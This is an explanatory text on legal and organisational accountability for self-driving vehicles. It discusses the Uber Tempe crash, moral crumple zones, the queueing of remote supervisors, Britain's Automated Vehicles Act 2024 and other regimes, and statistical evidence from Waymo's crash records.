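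Arrows on the shuttle company's diagram show that the supervisor has a duty to reject unsafe manoeuvres, that she uses live video to do so, and that the video depends on the manufacturer's cameras and a phone network. The team applies the prompt "late" to the video. If the picture arrives three seconds late, the supervisor may approve a move into a gap in the traffic that has already closed. She still has the duty but lacks the means to fulfil it, and nobody on the diagram has the task of noticing the delay. The company therefore gives the manufacturer the new task of disabling the approval button whenever the delay exceeds half a second.

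The head of operations' role needs the same scrutiny because, in the diagram, this person must ensure that shuttles cross dead junctions safely but cannot see any junction. This duty is reasonable only if the head of operations can decide what counts as "clear", see the test results, and withdraw the standing approval at any time.

A team's safeguards can also create the problem the team is looking for. Ryan and colleagues applied the method to software that predicts whether a patient with type 2 diabetes has a high risk of complications in the next six months. They considered how the prediction could mislead and proposed safeguards. Most of these gave more work to the doctor, who had to discuss the results with the patient, study the software's explanations and rely on clinical expertise. The doctor could end up as a "liability sink", who takes the blame for faults that other people introduced.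 The diagram showed this, but the team still had to decide what to do about it. So far, the method is supported mainly by expert review, and Ryan and colleagues have not shown that it prevents accidents.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had installed its own self-driving software in a Volvo. It employed an operator to sit at the wheel, watch the road and take over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last few seconds:

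| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The operator looks down towards her phone, which is streaming a television show. |
| 5.6 | The software detects Herzberg but classifies her as a vehicle. |
| 3.9 | The car comes out of a bend. An attentive driver would now have Herzberg in view. |
| 1.2 | The software registers an emergency and holds off braking for one second. |
| About 1 | The operator looks up. |
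| 0.02 | She begins to steer. |
| 0 | The car hits Herzberg at 39 mph. |

The software then reclassified Herzberg several times, as a bicycle and as an unknown object. Each time, it discarded her previous positions, so it could not predict her path. It also made no allowance for pedestrians crossing outside marked crossings, although Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times and operators had occasionally encountered them.

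Uber's engineers had added the one-second delay to avoid hard braking for false alarms and to let the operator take over. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the crash altogether, not just soften the impact. In the hierarchy, the software had a limit on its braking and passed the problem up to the operator, who had about a second left to solve it.

Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking to avoid radar interference. In later simulations and track tests, a standard Volvo of the same model avoided the collision or hit the pedestrian at a lower speed. Five months before the crash, Uber had cut the operators in each car from two to one. Cameras recorded the operators, and the footage could have revealed phone use, but supervisors rarely looked at it.

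Even so, the NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. It estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start responding in time to prevent the crash. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's crossing and Arizona's lax supervision of testing.

The legal consequences were more lopsided. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and the company settled the family's claim without admitting liability. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was charged with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation (BusinessLive, 2023). If she completes it, the court could reclassify her felony as a misdemeanour, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an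 article in the Arizona State Law Journal.

Ryan and colleagues diagrammed the case before and after the crash. In the second diagram, the collision warning is "late", and the risk analysis and safety culture are "insufficient". A table lists four failings by Uber, in monitoring its operator, analysing risk, disabling the brakes and fostering a safety culture. All four contributed to the crash, and liability for each is listed as "not tested".

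### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who absorbs the blame for a failure over which she had limited control. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. By absorbing the blame, the person protects the reputation of the technology and of those who designed and manage it.

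Elish developed the idea from older accidents, including the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Ice blocked the airliner's speed sensors over the Atlantic, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots, who pulled the nose up until the plane stalled. The angle then became so steep that the computer rejected the reading and stopped the stall warning. Lowering the nose was the right response, but whenever a pilot did so, the reading became valid again and the warning returned. All 228 people on board died, and American headlines focused on the pilots' mistakes.

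Elish attributes part of the problem to certification. An autopilot meets its standard if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over, but no certificate covers the handover itself. If the pilot then fails, the autopilot has officially worked, so the pilot is the only part of the system that can have malfunctioned.

The operator does not always get the blame. In the 1980s, a software fault caused the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine to give at least six patients massive overdoses. The technicians could not tell that anything was wrong, because the machine indicated that it had delivered no dose. Investigators had months to trace the fault to the manufacturer before the accidents became widely known. Elish expects moral crumple zones mainly where an accident gets immediate publicity and the operator could see that something was wrong.

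The Tempe crash had both features, and within days the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault. But Elish wrote before the NTSB published its final report, and the operator is not a clear example of someone blamed for what she could not control. She had chosen to stream a show, and earlier in the trip she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight. The time an attentive operator would have had also weakens the argument that her job required instant reactions.

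The concept fits better as a criticism of how little blame others received. People are very poor at watching for rare failures, and the NTSB found that they get worse at it as the automation improves. Uber gave one person that task, then took away her colleague and the backup brakes. She deserved some blame, but she should not have been the only one to face criminal charges.

### Time, information and authority

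Human supervision can still work if the supervisor has enough time, the right information and real authority. Elish notes that air travel has become much safer overall with highly automated aircraft. After the crash in Tempe, Uber put a second operator back in each car and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift. A new camera system alerted the operator and a supervisor whenever the operator looked away for several seconds. Uber also re-enabled the Volvo's emergency braking and phased out the one-second delay. The NTSB said only that the oversight changes began to address the problem, which was fair because they had not yet been shown to work.

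The shuttle company can give supervisors time to decide by never relying on them to prevent an imminent collision. The shuttle brakes automatically and requests help once it has stopped or while it still has room to stop. Answering a request suits people better than watching ten screens for a fault that may not occur for months.

A remote supervisor can't judge a gap in traffic without knowing how old the picture is, so she depends on the connection as well as the cameras. In 2026, US Senator Ed Markey questioned seven companies about the people who help their vehicles remotely. Senator Markey's office (2026) found that connection delays varied between companies, which were apparently deciding for themselves how much delay was dangerous.

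Authority is harder to establish because companies give their remote staff different powers. Waymo's ordinary agents advise its cars but do not drive them. Only a specialist team based in the United States could move a stopped vehicle, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Aurora told Senator Markey's office that its driverless lorries follow a specialist's suggestion only if they can find a safe way to do so.

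All seven companies claimed that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but Senator Markey's office doubts this because of an NTSB investigation into an incident involving a Waymo. Whether the claim is true affects who is responsible. If a vehicle can reliably reject bad advice, an agent's mistake should be harmless, and any harm points to a fault in the vehicle too. If it cannot, the agent has more control than the word "advice" suggests and needs training and working conditions suited to that level of control.

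The shuttle company therefore writes down both sets of limits. A supervisor can let a shuttle cross a solid line, but she cannot stop it from braking for an obstacle. A statute might protect some users from prosecution for how a vehicle drives, but it would not help a supervisor see the situation more clearly or shorten her queue.

### Four supervisors and forty shuttles

The length of the queue depends on how the company organises its supervisors. On an ordinary day, each shuttle asks for help once every two hours on average. Each request occupies a supervisor for two minutes on average. She typically decides within the first half minute, then watches the manoeuvre and completes the log. (In a power cut she has to skip the watching and move on to the next shuttle.)

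Under the Stops requirement, a shuttle that halts in a traffic lane must start moving again within 60 seconds. If the supervisor needs 30 seconds to decide and the shuttle needs up to 20 to get going, she must pick up the request within ten. The company therefore requires supervisors to pick up at least 99 per cent of requests within ten seconds.

At present each supervisor has her own ten shuttles, which send her five requests an hour. They take up ten minutes of that hour, so the load looks light. But requests arrive at random, and one in six arrives while she is busy with another. If λ is the number of requests per hour and μ is the number she could handle per hour, the standard formula for a single queue gives the chance of waiting longer than a time *t*:

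P(wait > t) = (λ/μ) × e^(−(μ − λ)t)

With λ = 5, μ = 30 and *t* = 10 seconds (1/360 of an hour), the result is 0.155. About 16 per cent of requests wait longer than ten seconds, so the company misses its requirement by a wide margin.

The alternative is to put all 40 shuttles in one queue and let whichever supervisor is free take the next request. A request now has to wait only if all four are busy. The average number of busy supervisors, *a*, is 20/30, or two-thirds. The chance that all four are busy, C, comes from a formula by the Danish engineer A. K. Erlang:

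C = B / (1 + a + a²/2 + a³/6 + B), where B = (a⁴/24) × 4/(4 − a)

This gives C = 0.005. The chance of waiting longer than ten seconds is C × e^(−(120 − 20)/360), or about 0.004.

| | Separate queues | One shared queue |
|---|---|---|
| Time each supervisor is busy | 10 minutes an hour | 10 minutes an hour |
| Requests that find nobody free | 17% | 0.5% |
| Requests that wait over ten seconds | 16% | 0.4% |
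| Late answers across the fleet | About 3 an hour | About 1 every 13 hours |

Pooling meets the requirement without extra staff, because a supervisor no longer sits idle while a colleague has a queue. Both formulas assume that requests arrive independently and that handling times vary widely, with many short and a few long.

Larger pools of agents do even better. Waymo (2026) had about 70 agents on duty at a time for 3,000 cars, or 43 cars per agent. About half of the agents are in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). If Waymo's cars needed help as often and for as long as the shuttles do, each agent would be busy for 43 minutes an hour, but only about one request in a thousand would wait more than ten seconds. A large pool would not prevent long waits in a power cut, because requests would no longer be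 independent. Sharing a queue also doesn't help the shuttle company much when all 40 shuttles need help at once.

The shuttles' authorised power also affects the queue, because every action a shuttle may not take alone becomes a request. A rule that sends more decisions to a human can therefore leave that human too busy to answer in time. If the company tightened the limits so that each shuttle asked once an hour instead of once every two hours, about 4 per cent of requests would wait over ten seconds, even with pooling.

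Pooling makes it harder to tell who is accountable. With separate queues, the staff rota shows who was answerable for shuttle 17 at three o'clock, but with a shared queue any of the four could have been, and responsibility may pass to someone else ten minutes later. Sharing a queue also conflicts with the rule that a node reports to only one superior. Gillespie discusses a similar problem with a planetary rover that takes orders both from Earth and from visiting astronauts, and assumes a protocol that blocks remote instructions while a local leader is in charge.

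The company does the same for each request. When a supervisor picks one up, the software locks out the other three supervisors and enters her name in the log. She remains answerable for the request until she closes it or a colleague accepts it by name, for example at the end of a shift. Her console shows any earlier requests from the same shuttle, because a colleague may have refused the same manoeuvre two minutes before.

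If the log recorded only the operator's name, it would be easy to turn her into a moral crumple zone, the person blamed for a failure she had little control over. The log therefore also records the options the shuttle offered, the image she saw, how old that image was, and how many other requests were waiting. If she approved a bad crossing because the video had frozen, an investigator can see that from the same entry.

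## Deciding who answers in law before deployment

A log can show that a supervisor approved a crossing because her video had frozen, but not whether she, her employer or the manufacturer is legally responsible for the result. Legislation can decide much of this in advance by forbidding the machine to run until a named company has accepted specified duties. Those duties then become design requirements. If responsibility passes to a car's driver at a particular second, the car has to record when that happens. If a company must deal with stranded vehicles, it has to employ enough people to do so.

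Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets out who is legally responsible for a self-driving vehicle before it is deployed, although most of the Act is not yet in force. It followed a four-year review by the Law Commissions of England and Wales and of Scotland.

### The self-driving test

The Secretary of State for Transport may authorise a vehicle only if it passes the *self-driving test*. To pass, the vehicle must have a feature that its makers intend for autonomous travel, and that feature must be able to drive it safely and legally. The test applies to particular places and circumstances, so a shuttle could pass for mapped town streets but not for driving in snow.

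Under the 2024 Act, a vehicle travels "autonomously" only if equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it "with a view to immediate intervention" in the driving. The definition therefore affects staffing. Uber's test car in Tempe would not have qualified, because immediate intervention was the operator's job. The shuttles should qualify, since they brake for themselves and the supervisors only answer requests.

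After approving a manoeuvre, however, the company's supervisor watches until the shuttle has finished. If she is there to press a stop button, a regulator could argue that the shuttle is not travelling autonomously while she watches. The company therefore writes into her job description that she watches to complete the log and answer further requests. It must also make sure this is true, which means testing that the shuttle can finish or abandon the manoeuvre safely without her.

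To drive "legally", a vehicle must have an acceptably low risk of committing a *traffic infraction*, which is anything that would be an offence, or bring a penalty charge, if a person had been in control. Offences that depend on the driver's state of mind are excluded, because the Act assumes that nobody can prove what this imaginary driver was thinking. An illegal U-turn would count, so a British regulator would have the procedure that the police in San Bruno lacked.

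### Two companies with different duties

Every authorised vehicle must have an *authorised self-driving entity*, a company (probably the manufacturer or software developer) with general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle continues to pass the test. The company must be competent, of good repute and financially sound, and a public register lists its name.

A vehicle that runs with nobody inside who could take control also needs a *licensed no-user-in-charge operator*, which has general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems during a journey. The self-driving entity is answerable for the driving itself, such as when a shuttle misjudges a gap, while the operator is primarily responsible if 40 shuttles are stuck at failed traffic lights because nobody is answering their requests for help. One organisation may hold both roles, according to the Department for Transport's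 *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025).

Anyone who runs a driverless vehicle on the road without an authorised feature and a licensed operator commits an offence, with a maximum sentence of two years in prison, or life if the vehicle kills someone. The person has a defence if they did not know, and could not reasonably have known, that these were missing.

### When the person in the car is answerable

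Some cars will drive themselves for only part of a journey. While the car is driving itself, a person in it who could take control is the *user-in-charge*. She is immune from prosecution for how the car drives. If she must take over, the car issues a *transition demand*, which gives her a fixed period to do so.

Suppose the period is ten seconds and the car issues its demand at 8:00:00:

| Time | What the car does, still driving itself | Can the user-in-charge be prosecuted for it? |
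|---|---|---|
| 7:59:50 | Breaks the speed limit | No |
| 8:00:06 | Crosses a solid white line illegally | No, because the ten seconds are still running |
| 8:00:12 | Runs a red light | Yes, unless the car broke its own duty to deal safely with a user who fails to take over |

If she takes over at 8:00:08 and the car has just put her in the wrong lane, she keeps her immunity for the consequences as long as she drives as a careful and competent driver would. The immunity does not cover unpaid tolls or a car she leaves parked illegally. It also does not cover her own condition, so she is not allowed to be drunk. She loses it if she tampers with the car so that it drives itself outside the authorised places.

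A motorist who relies on the immunity has to prove that she was the user-in-charge at the time and that the transition period had not ended. She could hardly prove this from memory, so the car has to record when the feature engaged and disengaged, when it issued the demand and when she took control. *Shaping the future of automated vehicles*, a summary of the government's plans by the law firm Slaughter and May, adds emergency manoeuvres and collisions to this list. The government is considering making companies keep key data for up to 39 months, three months longer than the usual time limit for personal injury claims.

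Anyone who might legally be the user-in-charge must be able to perceive the car's demand to take over, so a chime alone would not be enough for a deaf driver. The car must drive safely throughout the handover and give the user-in-charge enough time to prepare and take control. The time requirement rules out the instant takeover that Porter and colleagues gave as an example of an unrealistic role.

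None of this protects the shuttle company's supervisors, because a user-in-charge must be in the vehicle and the supervisors are in an office. They face less legal risk than a driver because they do not drive, but a prosecutor could still charge a careless supervisor under other laws, such as the one requiring employees to take reasonable care for other people's safety.

### Candour and sanctions

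The regulator will depend heavily on what companies disclose about their own vehicles, so the 2024 Act makes it a crime to give false or misleading safety information or to withhold information the regulator requires. Information is relevant to safety if it would change a reasonable observer's view of how safely the vehicle is likely to travel. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. A company has a defence if it took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence.

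The maximum sentence rises to 14 years if someone is killed or seriously injured in the kind of incident that the missing information would have warned of. Suppose a manufacturer conceals test results showing that its shuttles often fail to detect cyclists in low sun. If a shuttle then seriously injures a cyclist in those conditions, the aggravated offence could apply. If the injury results from brake failure, only the basic offence could apply, because the concealed results gave no warning of that fault.

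Regulations may require each company to nominate an individual who is responsible for the information it supplies. If the company commits an offence, so does the nominee, unless she can prove her own due diligence. A court must ignore the company's due diligence defence when it decides whether she is guilty, so she could be convicted even if the company is not. That is fair if she was careless, but less fair if her colleagues kept the bad results from her and she cannot show that she asked for them. Nobody can be nominated without consent, and a sensible nominee would refuse unless she had access to the raw data and the power to stop a submission. Senior managers are also guilty if they consent to the offence or connive in it.

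For other failures, the government can issue three kinds of notice. A *compliance notice* requires a company to fix the problem. A *redress notice* requires it to make amends to road users, even for "inconvenience or annoyance", so it could cover drivers stuck behind a stranded shuttle. A *monetary penalty notice* imposes a fine, up to a maximum that regulations have yet to set. The government can also vary, suspend or withdraw the vehicle's authorisation, even for a single traffic infraction.

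### How much of the Act is in force

The general provisions took effect when the Act became law on 20 May 2024. On 1 January 2026, two sections extended the older offences of tampering with vehicles and fitting or supplying unsuitable parts to cover software, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Sections 55 and 56 of Automated Vehicles Act entered into force*. The permit scheme for driverless passenger services began on 15 May 2026, but without its civil sanctions, as Digital Policy Alert's entry on Part 5 records. Rules reserving certain marketing terms for authorised vehicles start on 7 January 2027, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime*.

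The official annotated text, up to date to 11 June 2026, still marked all of Part 1, the core of the scheme, as not in force. That part contains the self-driving test, both companies' duties, the candour offences and the sanctions. The user-in-charge's immunity applies only in an authorised vehicle, so nobody can have it yet. A minister told Parliament's Transport Committee in June to expect the full framework by late 2027, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses, Department for Transport* (2026). The older route to automatic insurance cover is also unused. Allchorne, Folan and McCabe (2026), of the law firm DAC Beachcroft, noted that the government had not listed any vehicles under the 2018 Act.

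### How safe is safe enough?

The government cannot authorise any automated vehicle until both Houses of Parliament have voted to approve a *Statement of Safety Principles*. The statement must aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and for safer roads overall. The Department for Transport published a draft on 17 June in its consultation paper, *Automated vehicles* (2026). The consultation closed on 9 September, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026).

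The draft contains ten principles, including that vehicles should follow traffic law and the Highway Code, respond to hazards proactively, behave predictably and stay within the limits of their design. The government set the minimum standard as "equivalent to" careful and competent drivers, although the Act allowed a higher one.

Critics call the careful and competent standard unambitious for a machine that never gets tired. The department replies that the standard is already higher than average human driving, since the average includes drunk and distracted drivers. It also argues that nobody has defined a higher standard, and that requiring one would depart from draft UN rules and delay vehicles that could save lives. In an earlier consultation, 56 per cent of respondents supported the standard and 39 per cent opposed it.

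Some respondents wanted a numerical standard instead, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. The department rejected this because collision figures arrive only after the decision to authorise, and because early fleets will be too small to produce statistically significant results. For example, if the shuttles' true average were two injury collisions a year, and collisions were independent, they would still have none in about one year in seven by chance (e⁻² ≈ 0.14).

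The draft relies on behaviour instead. The department reasons that if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, the fleet will be as safe as such drivers. This is plausible but does not necessarily follow, because machines can fail in ways that no careful person would. A vehicle whose vision system mistakes a pedestrian for a road sign in one frame out of thousands might drive faultlessly in every test.

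The principles are also still aims rather than checkable requirements. For instance, they set no measure for "predictable", and the first one refers developers back to the Highway Code. ITS UK's *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), from a transport technology association, supports the draft but asks for clear definitions, objective metrics and practical evidence requirements.

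Some respondents to the 2025 call for evidence also complained about scrutiny, saying the plans relied too heavily on safety cases written by manufacturers, according to the Department for Transport's summary of responses, *Automated vehicles* (2026). Of those who answered the question, 45 per cent agreed with how the department expected to use the principles before deployment, and 23 per cent disagreed. These percentages are weak evidence of wider opinion because only 80 people and organisations responded, and the department's breakdown of the organisations lists no academic body, disability group or member of the vehicle supply chain.

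The draft leaves out cybersecurity and explainability, which the department prefers to regulate elsewhere. Omitting explainability matters for accountability. If a company cannot explain why its shuttle braked for a shadow, the law can still hold the company responsible, but the company may be unable to comply confidently with an order to prevent similar incidents.

### Germany, the EU and the armed forces

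Germany gives legal duties to an individual, whereas Britain gives them to a company. Germany's Road Traffic Act, amended in 2021, requires a *technical supervisor* for each driverless vehicle, a person who can switch it off remotely and approve manoeuvres it proposes. She need not watch the vehicle continuously. When it signals that it needs help, she may approve a manoeuvre only if the vehicle's data let her judge the situation and the manoeuvre would not endanger traffic. If the vehicle stops in a safe state, she must contact the passengers immediately. The vehicle's keeper must ensure that someone performs these tasks, and the manufacturer must assess the risks and provide training.

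Each of the shuttle company's four supervisors would have this role in Germany. That makes it very clear who should act, but it could also make a supervisor a moral crumple zone, blamed for failures she had little control over. German law reduces this risk by regulating her equipment too. The vehicle must refuse a manoeuvre that would endanger people, whereas American companies only claim that theirs would. The keeper must also store data on connection delays.

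The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, divides duties between the *provider*, which develops a system and markets it under its own name, and the *deployer*, which uses it professionally. The provider must design a high-risk system so that a person overseeing it can understand its limits, override it and stop it. The deployer must assign that oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties.

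The split would suit a carebot that counted as high-risk, for instance as a medical device that needs outside assessment. Its maker would have to build in a way to stop it, and the health care company would have to find someone able to use it. The elderly woman at home would not be a deployer, because the definition excludes personal use. This addresses one weakness of Gillespie's hierarchy, which made her the team leader even if she was confused.

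Road vehicles are mostly outside these duties. The AI Act leaves them to EU vehicle law, which must take the Act's design requirements into account in future rules, so a shuttle operator would not acquire a deployer's duties merely by running shuttles. The 2024 text applied most high-risk duties from 2 August 2026, and those for AI in products already covered by EU safety law from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 and August 2028 respectively, at the latest. A company planning for these duties should therefore take its dates from the current consolidated text, not from 2024 guidance.

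British military aviation makes named individuals at three levels of command, called *duty holders*, personally accountable for the risk to life from an activity, such as flying a type of drone from one base. It adopted this system after a Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board, and an inquiry by Charles Haddon-Cave criticised the Ministry of Defence for spreading responsibility for safety too thinly. A duty holder must reduce the risk until it is tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable. If she cannot, she must refer it to the duty holder above her or stop the activity.

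Personal accountability matters more in the armed forces because health and safety law allows the prosecution of people who work for the ministry but not of the ministry itself. The system also gives the accountable person the authority to refuse. Uber's operator had no such authority over the design of her car or the decision to remove her colleague. The system works less well for a town shuttle, because no single chain of command includes both the company and the manufacturer.

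### Whether naming one company lets others escape

If the law holds the manufacturer answerable for how a shuttle drives, a camera supplier and the shuttle company may take less care. This is a partly valid objection to Britain's Act, because its notices and fines apply only to self-driving entities and licensed operators. A supplier of faulty software might commit the offence of supplying an unsuitable part, but the regulator cannot send it an information notice.

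The government can fine the operator for breaching its own licence requirements, whatever happens to the manufacturer. If the operator's breach "wholly caused" a traffic infraction, the manufacturer receives no notice for it. Suppose a supervisor approves a crossing while viewing a frozen video image, in breach of the operator's licence, and the shuttle pulls out illegally. The manufacturer had agreed to disable the approval button when the video was late, but the cut-off failed. Both companies contributed, so the operator's breach did not wholly cause the infraction. The manufacturer can still receive a notice, and the operator may face its own penalty.

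Suppliers answer through *recourse*, in which the company that has paid recovers money from whoever caused the problem. Under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978, anyone who pays damages in England and Wales can claim a share from others liable for the same harm. Contracts can also cover costs such as repairs. If a supplier's faulty camera update makes the shuttles run red lights, and correcting the fleet costs the manufacturer £300,000, the supplier could have to pay that cost under their contract.

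But if that contract caps the supplier's liability at £100,000, the manufacturer loses the other £200,000, and a bankrupt supplier may pay nothing. Courts may also refuse to let a company pass on a penalty for its own wrongdoing, and no contract can transfer a criminal conviction. The manufacturer must also prove its claim against the supplier, so it needs a right to see the supplier's test records before anything goes wrong.

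Naming one company is still better, because otherwise the regulator or victim has to untangle the supply chain first. Unlike a cyclist, the manufacturer chose its suppliers and can negotiate with them. The shuttle company is in a weaker position because it is a small customer and may have to accept the manufacturer's standard terms. It should insist on access to data, even if it has to accept worse financial terms in return.

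### The duties and records for the shuttles

The company could begin with a pilot under the permit scheme. The first permits will last about 12 to 18 months, according to Digital Policy Alert's entry on the permit regulations. An 18-month permit granted in December 2026 would run until mid-2028, past the expected start of the full framework, so the company assigns roles now as if the whole Act applied. The manufacturer agrees to be the self-driving entity, and the company will apply for the operator's licence.

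| Role | Who holds it | Duty | Source of the duty | Record that proves it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised self-driving entity | Manufacturer | Keep the shuttles able to drive safely and legally in the authorised places | The Act | Test results and a signed release for every software version |
| Licensed operator | Shuttle company | Detect and respond to problems during journeys | The Act | Times of each request, pick-up and answer; staff rota; maintenance sheets |
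| Permit holder | Shuttle company | Meet the conditions of the passenger permit | The Act | The permit, with dated evidence for each condition |
| Nominated individual | One person at each company | Answer for the safety information sent to the government | The Act, if regulations require it | Written consent; a copy of each submission with the raw data behind it |
| Head of operations | Shuttle company employee | Keep the standing approval for dead traffic lights safe, or withdraw it | Company rule | Signed approval, definition of "clear", test results and review dates |
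| Remote supervisor | Whoever picks up the request | Approve or reject manoeuvres within her authorised power | Company rule | Her name, the options, the image and its age, and the number of requests waiting |

While filling in the table, the company finds a mistake. It wrote the exception for dead traffic lights by itself, and its head of operations signed it, but the manufacturer will be answerable for how the exception makes a shuttle drive. If a shuttle carelessly crossed a junction with dead lights, the manufacturer could be penalised for a rule it had never seen. The company therefore sends the manufacturer the wording and the results of the simulated power cut, and keeps the exception switched off until the manufacturer has tested it and signed the same log entry. The manufacturer must also check that the authorisation covers junctions with dead lights. If the authorisation doesn't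 cover them, the shuttles have to wait there, and the company counts the delays against its Stops requirement until the government varies the authorisation.

The Answers requirement needs a change too. The company promised to hand over a shuttle's record of an event within five working days, but the manufacturer holds the sensor data. The contract now requires the manufacturer to deliver that data within two working days, and both companies to keep their records for 39 months. An official information notice could set a shorter deadline, so the company tests the manufacturer twice a year by requesting the data for a randomly chosen journey and timing the reply.

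## Gathering evidence of reliability

The records that the shuttle company and the manufacturer keep for legal purposes are also evidence of reliability. Injury crashes are rare, so a small fleet can run for years before the most obvious measure, a count of miles and crashes, is very informative.

### How many miles are enough

Let *r* be a shuttle's chance of an injury crash in any one mile, and suppose that each mile is independent of the others. The fleet completes *n* miles without such a crash with probability (1 − r)^n, which is almost exactly e^(−rn) when r is small. To claim with confidence *C* that its rate is below r, the company has to drive so far that a fleet with a rate of r would have only a 1 − C chance of a clean record:

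e^(−rn) = 1 − C, which gives n = −ln(1 − C) / r

The Injuries requirement allows two crashes in 2 million miles, or one per million. Since −ln(0.05) is about 3.0, the fleet must drive 3.0 million miles without an injury crash to reach 95 per cent confidence, which takes 18 months. If it has one crash along the way, the required distance comes from solving e^(−rn) × (1 + rn) = 0.05 instead, and rises to about 4.7 million miles, or nearly two and a half years.

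The company has to choose one of these plans before it starts. If it aims for 3.0 million miles and extends the test to 4.7 million after a crash, it gives a bad fleet two chances to pass. A fleet with exactly one crash per million miles would then pass 7.6 per cent of the time, instead of the 5 per cent the company had promised.

Here, 95 per cent confidence means that a fleet at or above the limit would pass the test at most one time in 20. It does not mean that the shuttles are 95 per cent likely to be safe, because that probability also depends on what the company knew about them before the test.

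Frequent failures are much easier to measure. The Stops requirement allows one breach per 10,000 miles, and the fleet could show that it does better by driving 30,000 miles without a breach, which would take five and a half days. Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, applied the same formula to deaths, using human drivers' rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Showing a lower rate would take 275 million miles without a death, or 12.5 years for 100 test cars driving day and night at 25 mph. Estimating the death rate to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles and about 96 deaths.

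Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not show that self-driving cars were safe, because Google's fleet, which later became Waymo, had driven 1.3 million miles at the time. The US death rate has been between about 1.1 and 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). At those rates, the formula gives 214 to 272 million miles, which would take the shuttles more than a century.

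### What Waymo's record shows

Waymo has now driven about that far. Its *Safety Impact* data cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026. Because its cars do crash, Waymo compares their crash rate with that of human drivers instead of using the failure-free formula. Its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers, a reduction of 82 per cent. They were in about 182 injury crashes, compared with about 1,023 expected at the human rate.

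The result depends on how Waymo calculated the human crash rate. Waymo started with police crash records and mileage data for the counties where its cars operate, left out motorways, and gave more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also counted the vehicles involved in crashes rather than the crashes themselves. The average crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so dividing the number of crashes by the total mileage of all vehicles would have made human drivers look nearly twice as safe.

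Waymo also raised the human figure to allow for the estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. This is the most debatable step, because the estimate is national and reporting may vary between cities. Even without this adjustment, though, the human rate would be about 2.6, and Waymo's would still be 74 per cent lower.

For each rate, Waymo calculates a 95 per cent confidence interval with the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare, independent events. For 182 crashes in 271.3 million miles, the interval runs from 0.58 to 0.78 crashes per million miles. This corresponds to a reduction of between 79 and 85 per cent, so chance alone does not explain it. The interval allows only for chance in the number of crashes, so an error in the human rate would not widen it.

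The comparison is with all drivers, including drunk ones and those in old cars. Britain's draft standard is higher, that of a careful and competent driver. Waymo says nobody has the mileage data to work out a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers. An insurance study covering 25 million miles did account for the age of cars, and found that Waymo's cars led to 90 per cent fewer injury claims than recent models driven by people.

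Another objection is that Waymo's cars often travel empty, which leaves fewer people to be injured in a crash. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, examined crash reports from every US operator that files them and found that 52 per cent of driverless crashes involved an empty vehicle. Among the crashes Jang compared, someone was hurt in 28 per cent of those involving driverless vehicles and 66 per cent of those involving human drivers. When Jang counted only occupied driverless vehicles, the driverless figure rose to 44 per cent, so empty vehicles accounted for about 42 per cent of the gap.

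That gap concerns how often a crash hurts somebody, so it does not mean that 42 per cent of Waymo's reduction is spurious. Waymo replies that airbags fire whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes in which an airbag fired in any vehicle are also down by 82 per cent. So empty cars probably exaggerate the reduction in injuries somewhat, but they cannot explain most of it.

Waymo's advantage is smallest in rear-end crashes. Those causing injury fell by only 48 per cent and make up nearly half of the 182. Usually the other driver hit Waymo's car. Jang found that in the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless vehicles were struck about eight times as often as they struck another vehicle. Braking for no reason would produce the same pattern, but Waymo's cars would then also be hit from behind more often than cars driven by humans. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS),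 which American insurers fund, found that they were hit from behind 40 per cent less often, Smart Cities Dive reports.

IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* summarises the institute's own count of crashes serious enough to report to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 64, a rate 68 per cent below that of human drivers in the same places. Its injury crash rate was 81 per cent lower, close to Waymo's own figure. The results varied by city, from 76 per cent fewer reportable crashes in Phoenix to 4 per cent more in Austin. But Collision Repair Mag notes that Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles in Austin. Human drivers would have had roughly two reportable crashes in that distance, too few for the 4 per cent difference to be meaningful.

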